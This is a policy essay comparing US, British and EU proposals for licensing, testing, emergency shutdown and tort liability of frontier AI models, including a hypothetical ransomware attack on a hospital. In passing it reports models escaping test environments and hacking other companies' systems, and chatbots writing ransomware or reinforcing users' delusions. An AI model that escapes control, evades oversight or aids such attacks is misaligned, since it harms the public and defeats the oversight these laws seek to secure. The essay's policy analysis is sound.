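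The Center's drafters seem to have expected a constitutional challenge. Their severability clause required a court that found part of the Act unconstitutional to amend that part so as to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, paraphrased this as "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". Mowshowitz thought the clause was sensible, because striking out one provision could leave the rest useless. The clause might not have helped much in practice, since American courts are usually reluctant to rewrite statutes.

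### Who would benefit from official discretion?

A permit system that scores applicants on their reputation and their record of forecasting capabilities can also favour companies that officials already know and that have built frontier models before. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's aims, warned that the reputation factor might be a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit or locking out newcomers. Guha and colleagues call this kind of mismatch an "alignment problem", where a rule meant to serve one goal misses it or damages another.

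He also explained the drawback of removing the discretion. A company determined to evade a fixed list of technical rules can satisfy each of them while ignoring their purpose, so guarding against such a company would require much stricter rules for everyone. Officials who can consider whether an applicant is acting in good faith can be more lenient with those that are, but they can also use this discretion to reward friends.

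The Center's bill offered some protection against favouritism through random panels, conflict-of-interest rules and appeals. Random selection makes it hard to arrange a friendly panel, but it also makes decisions less predictable, and a rich company can survive an unfavourable panel more easily than a start-up can. S. 5616 addressed favouritism more directly by excluding reputation and limiting the review to test results, safeguards and compliance with the Act.

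Officials have used discretion even without a licensing law. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the Trump administration's export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos from public access. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers but declined to publish it. The center wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. A published permit procedure has faults, but it would give a company a deadline and a decision it could challenge.

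### Would officials know what to test, and how?

Drug regulators can refuse a drug because controlled clinical trials are an accepted way to find out whether it works. Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons to doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. Models change constantly, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, those harms may spread well beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They do not rule out approval, but expect that governments would first have to learn from milder rules and better tests.

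The Center's rubrics would have been hard to apply. An applicant for a training permit would have earned credit for a theory predicting how the model's capabilities would develop, but developers have often been surprised by their own models. Evidence of "robust" alignment is also hard to define. S. 5616 had a more practical standard, because researchers can compare what people can do with and without a model. That standard would have been less useful for unfamiliar dangers, such as a model evading its developer's control, where a comparison with what an unaided person could do would not be very informative.

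The proposals included pay and staffing measures to address the shortage of expertise. The agency the Center proposed could have hired faster than usual and paid 150% of normal base pay in many posts. S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million and let its office fill up to 50 posts outside ordinary civil service rules. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more.

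Someone with experience of legislation told Mowshowitz that an existing agency would handle the Center's scheme better than a new one, since it would already have managers and enforcement staff. A new agency might more easily attract technical talent and move quickly, and Mowshowitz left the question open. S. 5616 took a middle course by placing a new office in an existing department, but it gave the office only one year to set up reporting procedures, design the evaluation, write the rubrics and issue regulations.

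### From permission to a power to stop

Later federal bills kept the testing but mostly dropped the permit. The Center for AI Policy published a successor bill in April 2025, which it described as establishing "critical testing requirements for advanced AI systems". Hawley and Blumenthal, who had called for a licence two years earlier, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the act would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme before putting them on the market. This requirement makes testing a condition of release, but it would become a licence only if officials could also refuse a model because of its results.

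The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 goes into more detail. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, Jay Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier oversight only seven weeks after that draft. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

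One clause of the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register, although its wording resembles a licensing requirement. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, and must pay a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the official who receives it cannot reject a properly completed one. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

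The bill does require a licence for the independent verification organisations that very large developers would have to hire. These private bodies would check whether developers are controlling catastrophic risks. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if, for example, those methods became obsolete or models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. The organisation would keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy but the developer had failed to act.

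The verifier reports at least every six months, to the developer and the department at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The verifier cannot veto a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

Licensing verifiers spares the department from testing every model, but the department still has to judge whether the verifiers' tests are sound. The lack of technical standards is therefore a problem for licensing verifiers instead of models. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risks. Each verifier applying for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods for assessing that, so two verifiers might reach different answers about the same company.

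The department may also struggle to carry out its duties under the bill. The commerce secretary appoints an under secretary for AI security, who has 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for what counts as a substantial change to a model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office" unless Congress does more to establish and fund it.

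### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary's main power under the FRONTIER Act is to suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. The order can cover a model's release and also its development and internal use, which S. 5616 did not cover. To issue one, the secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

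Before serving a provisional order, the secretary should normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip that step if the danger is too imminent. If the secretary serves the order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order lapses on 15 April unless a final one has replaced it.

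A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. Orders normally extend to fine-tuned copies of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring ten years in prison.

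A developer cannot ask a judge to review the evidence for a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, although it can bring a constitutional claim earlier. In the example, the company might have to keep its model switched off for about six weeks before any court considered whether the secretary was right. The court could then overturn the final order only on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful. This is a much weaker safeguard than the prompt court ruling that *Freedman* requires, but the order depends on a narrower and more urgent finding than a refusal under the permit bills.

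Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. The clause might have blocked the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but only if the government had relied substantially on that kind of risk to justify them. An official could still restrict a model on other grounds.

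Other proposals from 2026 would also let the government stop a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a July bill from the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far the power would go. It would effectively be a licensing requirement if every advanced model had to wait for a government decision, but closer to S. 5616 if officials could only object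 to particular models.

The third is the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and bring in outsiders to check companies' work. The government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override many state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Jacobs justified the plan by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

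A power to stop a model is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time. A licence requires the developer to supply evidence and wait for approval, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it publish its report on a new model on the day of release, when the verifier's last full assessment could be almost six months old. The verifier must file an extra report within seven days if it concludes that its earlier findings no longer hold, and developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, but both duties can begin after the model is in use. Klobuchar's condition for a Senate deal, that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, would help officials learn of dangers earlier if the testing came before release.

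## What Britain and the EU chose in place of a licence

British ministers, like the US senators negotiating in September 2026, have had to decide whether to make testing before release a legal duty. By December the ministers had decided against it. Labour called for a licence in opposition but has passed no law on frontier models since taking office in 2024. The EU does have a law, the AI Act, but it does not make frontier developers wait for approval. Most companies covered by the Act check their own products, and officials can intervene afterwards.

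### Powell's licence and the Conservative white paper

Lucy Powell, Labour's spokesperson on digital policy and culture, called for a licence in early June 2023, three weeks after Altman testified to the US Senate. She told the Guardian, in remarks reported by Fox News, that she wanted a system "where you have to have a license in order to build these models", and named medicines and nuclear power as good examples of such a system. She was more interested in controlling how companies built and managed the large language models behind many products than in banning particular uses.

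Of her two examples, drug approval resembles a licence to deploy a model. Nuclear licensing is closer to a licence "to build" one, because an operator needs a licence for the site before it builds a reactor there. A licence to build a model would therefore have covered training as well as release.

Powell did not choose between the two. She suggested that a body at arm's length from ministers could run the scheme. When a radio presenter asked how it would work, she said she did not "have all the answers" and would quickly put together a group to draw up some rules (The Spectator, *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck*, 2023). Labour never published a threshold, a test or an appeal procedure, so its licence was much vaguer than the American permit bills.

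The Conservative government had already chosen a different approach in its white paper of March 2023. The paper set out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with automated lending. Tech Monitor later described this as handing most of the problems to market regulators.

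Regulation by sector works best when a harm falls within one industry. It is weaker for general-purpose models, because a chatbot that helps someone write malicious code may not fall within any regulator's remit. Ministers partly accepted this in February 2024, when they said that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood. In May the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee supported the sector-based approach in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it proved inadequate.

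In November 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill, meaning one without government backing, to create an AI Authority. The authority would have coordinated the existing regulators, looked for gaps between them and accredited independent auditors. Businesses using AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer. But the bill did not require developers to get the authority's permission before training or releasing a model. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election stopped it from going further. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, and it has not become law.

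Holmes was still pressing the issue in June 2026, when he secured a Lords debate. Hansard (2026), the official record, quotes the Labour peer Baroness Alexander as saying that regulation across sectors "will come" and that the only question was when. She cited an American executive order "compelling" companies to submit new frontier models for review, although the order had made such testing voluntary. She also suggested that governments had treated early nuclear technology more strictly because they developed it in their own laboratories, whereas private companies are developing AI.

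### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour had scaled back its plans before it won power. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test results, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird. A company with alarming results would have had to disclose them but could still have released the model. The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but did not mention licences.

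The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, was more tentative still. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Bird & Bird noted that neither the speech nor the briefing notes explained what the requirements would be. Euronews (2024) reported that the government had stopped short of setting out a bill. Tech Monitor thought that one was coming, but no bill on frontier models followed.

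James Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) explains that Andy Burnham scattered responsibility for technology policy across government when he replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Regulation was already fragmented. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the British rules "patchy and confused" and criticised the lack of a single body to coordinate them. The government began to sound less certain about its approach that month. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson saying that ministers should not assume existing rules would always be enough.

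Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the cabinet table. In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that the government would not rely on law alone. As an example, he said that Parliament's laws to protect children in mills had achieved little until the government employed factory inspectors to enforce them in 1833.

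Narayan used the comparison to argue for expertise inside government, such as that of the AI Security Institute, which had more than a hundred technical staff. But the four original factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and the institute has no equivalent right to examine a model.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made much the same point the following month in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The institute is not a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. It therefore has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident, and it cannot make a company act if they disagree about whether a model is safe.

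The committee listed ten gaps in British law. For example, no statute gives the power to access models, requires safety evidence before release, or gives the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted stronger controls on how companies use models internally and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. A law that filled all these gaps would be stricter than registration. It would resemble S. 5616, the US Senate bill of December 2024, but would be a licence only if developers had to wait for approval.

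### Why British ministers still resist a law

Burnham responded on 30 November, in evidence to a committee of senior MPs. He had received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the four principles he proposed for an international agreement. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The technology should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

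According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles resembled many of the committee's own. But Burnham offered the principles to start a conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, and none of them would require a developer to get a licence.

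Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed one. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, and said that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). That same week the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

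Reynolds's worry is plausible for a medium-sized market that depends mostly on foreign developers. Constantin also reports that officials had a narrower concern, that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a new regulator. That access is valuable. The institute had just found that two OpenAI models could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

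But the risk of losing models depends on what the law requires. A developer that already lets the institute test its models early would lose little if Parliament made such testing compulsory. It would have a better reason to avoid Britain if a regulator could delay its launches for months. Reynolds did not distinguish between these two cases. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally it can, but a company that rejects the terms can stay out of the British market.

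The EU's experience is some evidence against the bleakest version of Reynolds's argument. Developers have kept releasing frontier models there since the AI Act's duties for such models began in August 2025. They have more reason to do so than they would in Britain, because the EU has more than six times as many people. But some have held products back. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU several models that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

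### What a company must do before selling a high-risk system in the EU

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, such as most scoring of people by their social behaviour. The next category, "high-risk" AI, has two groups. One is AI that forms part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The other is AI for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, education, credit, policing and border control. A system in this second group can be exempt if it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents, and does not profile people.

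Under Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, a company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, examine its training data for bias, and write technical documentation. The software must keep logs, come with clear instructions, allow a person to oversee it, and be suitably accurate and secure.

The company then carries out a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. For recruitment software, the company's own staff do this by comparing its quality controls, documents and design with the requirements. If they are satisfied, the company signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. It can then start selling. No official has to read the documents first, but the company must keep them for ten years and hand them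 over on request. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

Article 43 treats biometric systems, such as facial recognition in public places, more strictly. Makers can assess these systems themselves only if they fully apply official technical standards. Otherwise they need a certificate from a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. Where the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority assesses it instead. AI in medical devices goes through the outside review that medical-device law already requires.

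A product that needs a certificate cannot lawfully go on sale without one. This part of the Act works much like a licence, although the notified body that issues the certificate is often a private company. A certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the bodies writing the technical standards fell behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. That timetable would have given the recruitment company 16 more months to comply.

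### What developers of general-purpose models must do

General-purpose models follow a different procedure, with no CE mark or notified body. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a new model to keep technical documentation, give companies building on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

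Providers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above the 10^25 threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. If a developer realises on 1 March that a planned training run will cross the threshold, it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. It can begin the run while the Commission considers the notice.

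Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties continue after release.

The EU's AI Act describes developers' duties only in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. The code is voluntary, but following it is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

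Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to examine at least four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. They generally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

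A signatory sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time of release. It can send the full report up to 15 working days later if it has sent an interim version and is acting in good faith. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

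Unlike a licence condition, the promise to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable lets the company set the limit and decide whether the model meets it. The AI Office may disagree once it reads the report, but the model may already be on sale by then.

The differences between these procedures come down mostly to whether the company must wait for someone else's decision.

| Product or model | Who assesses it before release | Must the company wait for approval? | What authorities can do afterwards |
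|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software and most other listed uses | The maker | No | Order corrections, withdrawal or recall |
| Biometric system that does not fully follow official standards | A notified body, or a public authority for police and immigration systems | Yes | The same |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside review | A notified body | Yes | The same |
| General-purpose model | The provider | No | Demand documents, test the model, restrict or withdraw it |
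| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code | No | The same, and require measures to reduce systemic risk |

### The Commission's power to restrict a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It normally begins by asking for documents. If these don't show whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access to the model through the programming interface or by other means, and this can include access to the source code. A warning from the scientific panel can also prompt an investigation.

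Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores any of these requests can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers.

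This is the closest the Act comes to licensing frontier models. A developer that expects the Commission to object may well consult it before release, and notification during training gives officials time to raise concerns. A cautious company might wait until the AI Office seemed content, but it can lawfully release the model without a response. The Commission also needs grounds to restrict a model, whereas under a licence the company would have to show that the model deserved approval.

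The Commission can make a company switch off a model running on the company's own servers but, like the officials in S. 5616, it could do little about weights people had already downloaded. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Providers of the largest models must notify the Commission early, but its power over what they do with an unreleased model is much less clear than that of officials under the American FRONTIER Act, whose emergency orders would cover development and internal use.

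### The case for true licensing

Some Europeans wanted to require a real licence for high-risk systems. In 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert group advising the federal government, recommended official licensing for the more harmful algorithmic systems. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale developed the idea further in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). They propose that a high-risk system should be unlawful until its provider has justified it to a public authority. The provider would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction.

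Supporters of licensing doubt that punishment after the fact is enough. Outsiders often cannot see how an AI system reached a decision, so regulators find only some of the abuses. Lawsuits take years, and a large company may treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business. A licensing system makes the company produce the evidence, and its fees could help pay for the regulator, as drug companies' fees do in the United States.

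Late intervention can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but report that many users were distressed after losing services they had come to rely on. Checking a product before anyone depends on it would avoid some of this distress, but not all, because an authority might still have to revoke a licence if the product later turned out to be harmful.

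Their licence would depend heavily on purpose. They describe research in which software picked out people likely to have Parkinson's disease from tiny tremors in how they moved a computer mouse. A health service might get a licence to use this for early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against those people would not. An authority might allow facial recognition to find terrorists but not to fine speeding drivers. A scheme like this could govern a product with a definite use fairly precisely, but it would suit a frontier model less well, because such a model isn't built for a particular use.

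Malgieri and Pasquale call the Commission's original draft of the AI Act a "timid" version of control before sale. They object that its list of high-risk uses is rigid, that it contains no general principle of fairness, and that companies need not publish their justification. The final Act partly addresses these objections. It requires some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and explicitly requires providers to look for biases in their data that could lead to discrimination. But companies still keep most of the technical file private, and most still decide for themselves whether they comply.

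### Whether outside assessors could cope

The Act relies on self-assessment for a practical reason. According to its preamble, professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but other AI systems pose different risks, so outside assessment should be limited at first. Requiring it for every recruitment tool, exam marker and credit model would send many applications to organisations with little experience of judging such systems.

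Requiring outside certification can create a serious backlog, as it did for medical devices in the EU. In 2017 the EU tightened its rules and required more devices to be certified by notified bodies. The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU had to extend the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, partly because hospitals might otherwise have lost devices they needed.

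This is a strong objection to licensing everything at once, which Malgieri and Pasquale do not propose. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people, and extend the rules gradually. They concede that the existing institutions would need investment, and that someone still has to work out the grounds for refusing a licence and estimate what the first version would cost. The Act also allows a gradual approach, since the Commission can extend outside assessment to other listed uses if it considers whether notified bodies have the capacity.

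The objection is much weaker for frontier models. So few companies develop them that even a small office could examine each major release if it had the right staff. As with the American permit bills, the harder problem would be finding those staff and agreeing on what should justify a refusal.

Politics also shaped the Act. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and preferred codes of conduct. They wanted to protect European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The final text was stricter than they wanted, because its duties are binding and the Commission can enforce them, but developers still decide whether to release a model.

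## How American law and federal bills would make a developer pay for a user's misuse

A licence or a safety test may make it less likely that someone uses a model to do harm, but neither settles who pays if that happens. In the United States, that depends mostly on tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation. State judges have largely developed these rules case by case. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But she found few precedents on how careful developers must be or who pays for the damage.

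At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Josh Hawley argued that if a company recklessly makes an AI product and it crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He was mainly worried about AI agents that hack on their own. A victim's case against the developer is harder when a human user wanted the attack.

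Suppose a man with few technical skills persuades a chatbot to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write ransomware, a program that locks files until the owner pays. The attack forces the hospital to turn ambulances away. A woman having a stroke reaches another hospital 40 minutes late and loses the use of her right arm. Her losses come to $10 million. The man has no money, so she sues the chatbot's developer.

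### The patient's claim in negligence

She would probably start with negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who wrote the company-based proposal with Ball, considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The judge must first decide whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care. People who create a risk of physical injury normally owe reasonable care to anyone they endanger, including strangers. But judges often narrow that duty when the danger comes from customers' choices. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check that buyers have a driving licence. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty to market handguns more carefully. A judge may also reject a duty because of its wider consequences.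 California's Supreme Court did so in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which a woman said her husband had caught Covid at work and passed it on to her.

Ramakrishnan accepts that AI may need similar limits, but thinks it indefensible to say that developers owe nothing for misuse. The patient also has a stronger claim because her injury is physical. Negligence law protects people against physical injury much more readily than against financial loss, so the hospital might find it harder to recover its lost income.

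The next element is breach, a failure to take reasonable care. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Suppose that monitoring users' accounts for signs of ransomware would cost the developer $5 million a year and prevent an average of $10 million a year in damage, so that leaving it out looks careless. If the monitoring also blocked legitimate security work worth $8 million a year, its full cost would be $13 million, and a jury could reasonably side with the developer.

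The patient could strengthen her case by pointing to precautions other companies take. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests and suspend accounts. Ramakrishnan notes that in February 2026 OpenAI introduced a scheme in which people verify their identity before using its models for high-risk cybersecurity work.

She must then show that, with the missing safeguard in place, she would more likely than not have escaped the injury. The developer can argue that the man might have turned to another model or bought ready-made ransomware, or that the stroke might have disabled her anyway. After a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had gone to another city, but could not establish that the delay had killed her. The argument about other models will get stronger as more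 models gain the same capabilities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest step for the patient to prove, because the developer need only have foreseen harm of this general kind, not this particular man or hospital. Leading AI companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for misuse, and laws in California and New York require large developers to publish their precautions against the most serious kinds of misuse. A company that has written about AI-assisted cyberattacks would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable.

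The developer's remaining argument is that the man's crime, not its own carelessness, caused the injury. Lawyers call an event that comes between a careless act and an injury an "intervening cause", or a "superseding cause" if it relieves the careless party of liability. Courts used to treat almost any deliberate crime as superseding. In a 1910 Kentucky case, petrol spilled from a railway's derailed tank car and a man lit it with a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had been careless with the match, but not if he had started the fire on purpose.

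When deciding whether a careless party is liable for someone else's crime, most courts now ask whether the crime was one of the dangers that made care necessary. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because the landlord knew of earlier crimes there and had let security lapse. By the same reasoning, a developer that carelessly failed to guard against hackers misusing its model could not escape liability by blaming the hacker. But a court might not extend the rule that far, because a developer has no relationship with a stranger harmed by the hack, as a landlord does with his tenants.

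If the patient wins, she may be able to collect all $10 million from the developer in a state with joint and several liability, but only the developer's own share in other states.

### The same case as a product claim, and under strict liability

To bring a product liability claim, the patient would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If the court treated the model as a service, the patient would be left with an ordinary negligence claim. Product liability law also generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not cover a stolen model or one that the company used only internally.

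The plaintiff would then mainly have to show that the design was defective, usually by identifying a safer one that the developer could reasonably have used. She could point to a version of the model that reliably refused to write ransomware, but she would have to show that it would still have been useful to honest programmers. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. That test is hard to apply here because the consumer was the attacker and the chatbot did what he wanted. A claim over missing warnings would be even weaker, since he already knew that ransomware was harmful.

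Ramakrishnan proposes that negligence law let an injured person take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model's behavior closely resembles a deliberate wrong or crime, or is clearly less safe than people are entitled to expect. His clearest examples are a chatbot that encourages suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. A chatbot that writes ransomware for an openly criminal user might also qualify, but one that answers an innocent-looking question about network security probably would not.

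Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. American courts already impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, that remain very risky even when done carefully. But they have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous products. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a gun maker because the danger must come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of the product. The rule also excludes common activities, so it becomes less likely to cover frontier AI as more companies develop it.

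If a legislature imposed strict liability anyway, the patient would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack and that the attack worsened her stroke. The man's crime might not relieve the developer of liability. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up stored explosives to hide what they had taken, and Alaska's Supreme Court held the company storing them strictly liable for the damage.

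| | Negligence | Product defect | Strict liability for a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient must prove about the developer | It failed to take reasonable care | It distributed a defective model, usually one with a feasible safer design | It carried on an abnormally dangerous activity |
| Causal link | Reasonable care would have prevented the injury | The defect caused the injury | The model caused the injury |
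| Effect of the user's crime | No defence if it was the danger that called for care | No defence if the misuse was foreseeable, in most states | Uncertain |
| Biggest obstacle today | The judge may find no duty | The model may not count as a product | Courts rarely apply the rule to sellers |

### Whether Section 230 covers what a model writes

The developer might try to end the case early by invoking Section 230. This 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, so a developer whose chatbot writes ransomware may count as its provider, unlike a forum whose member posts it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, say that it does not protect generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested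 the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

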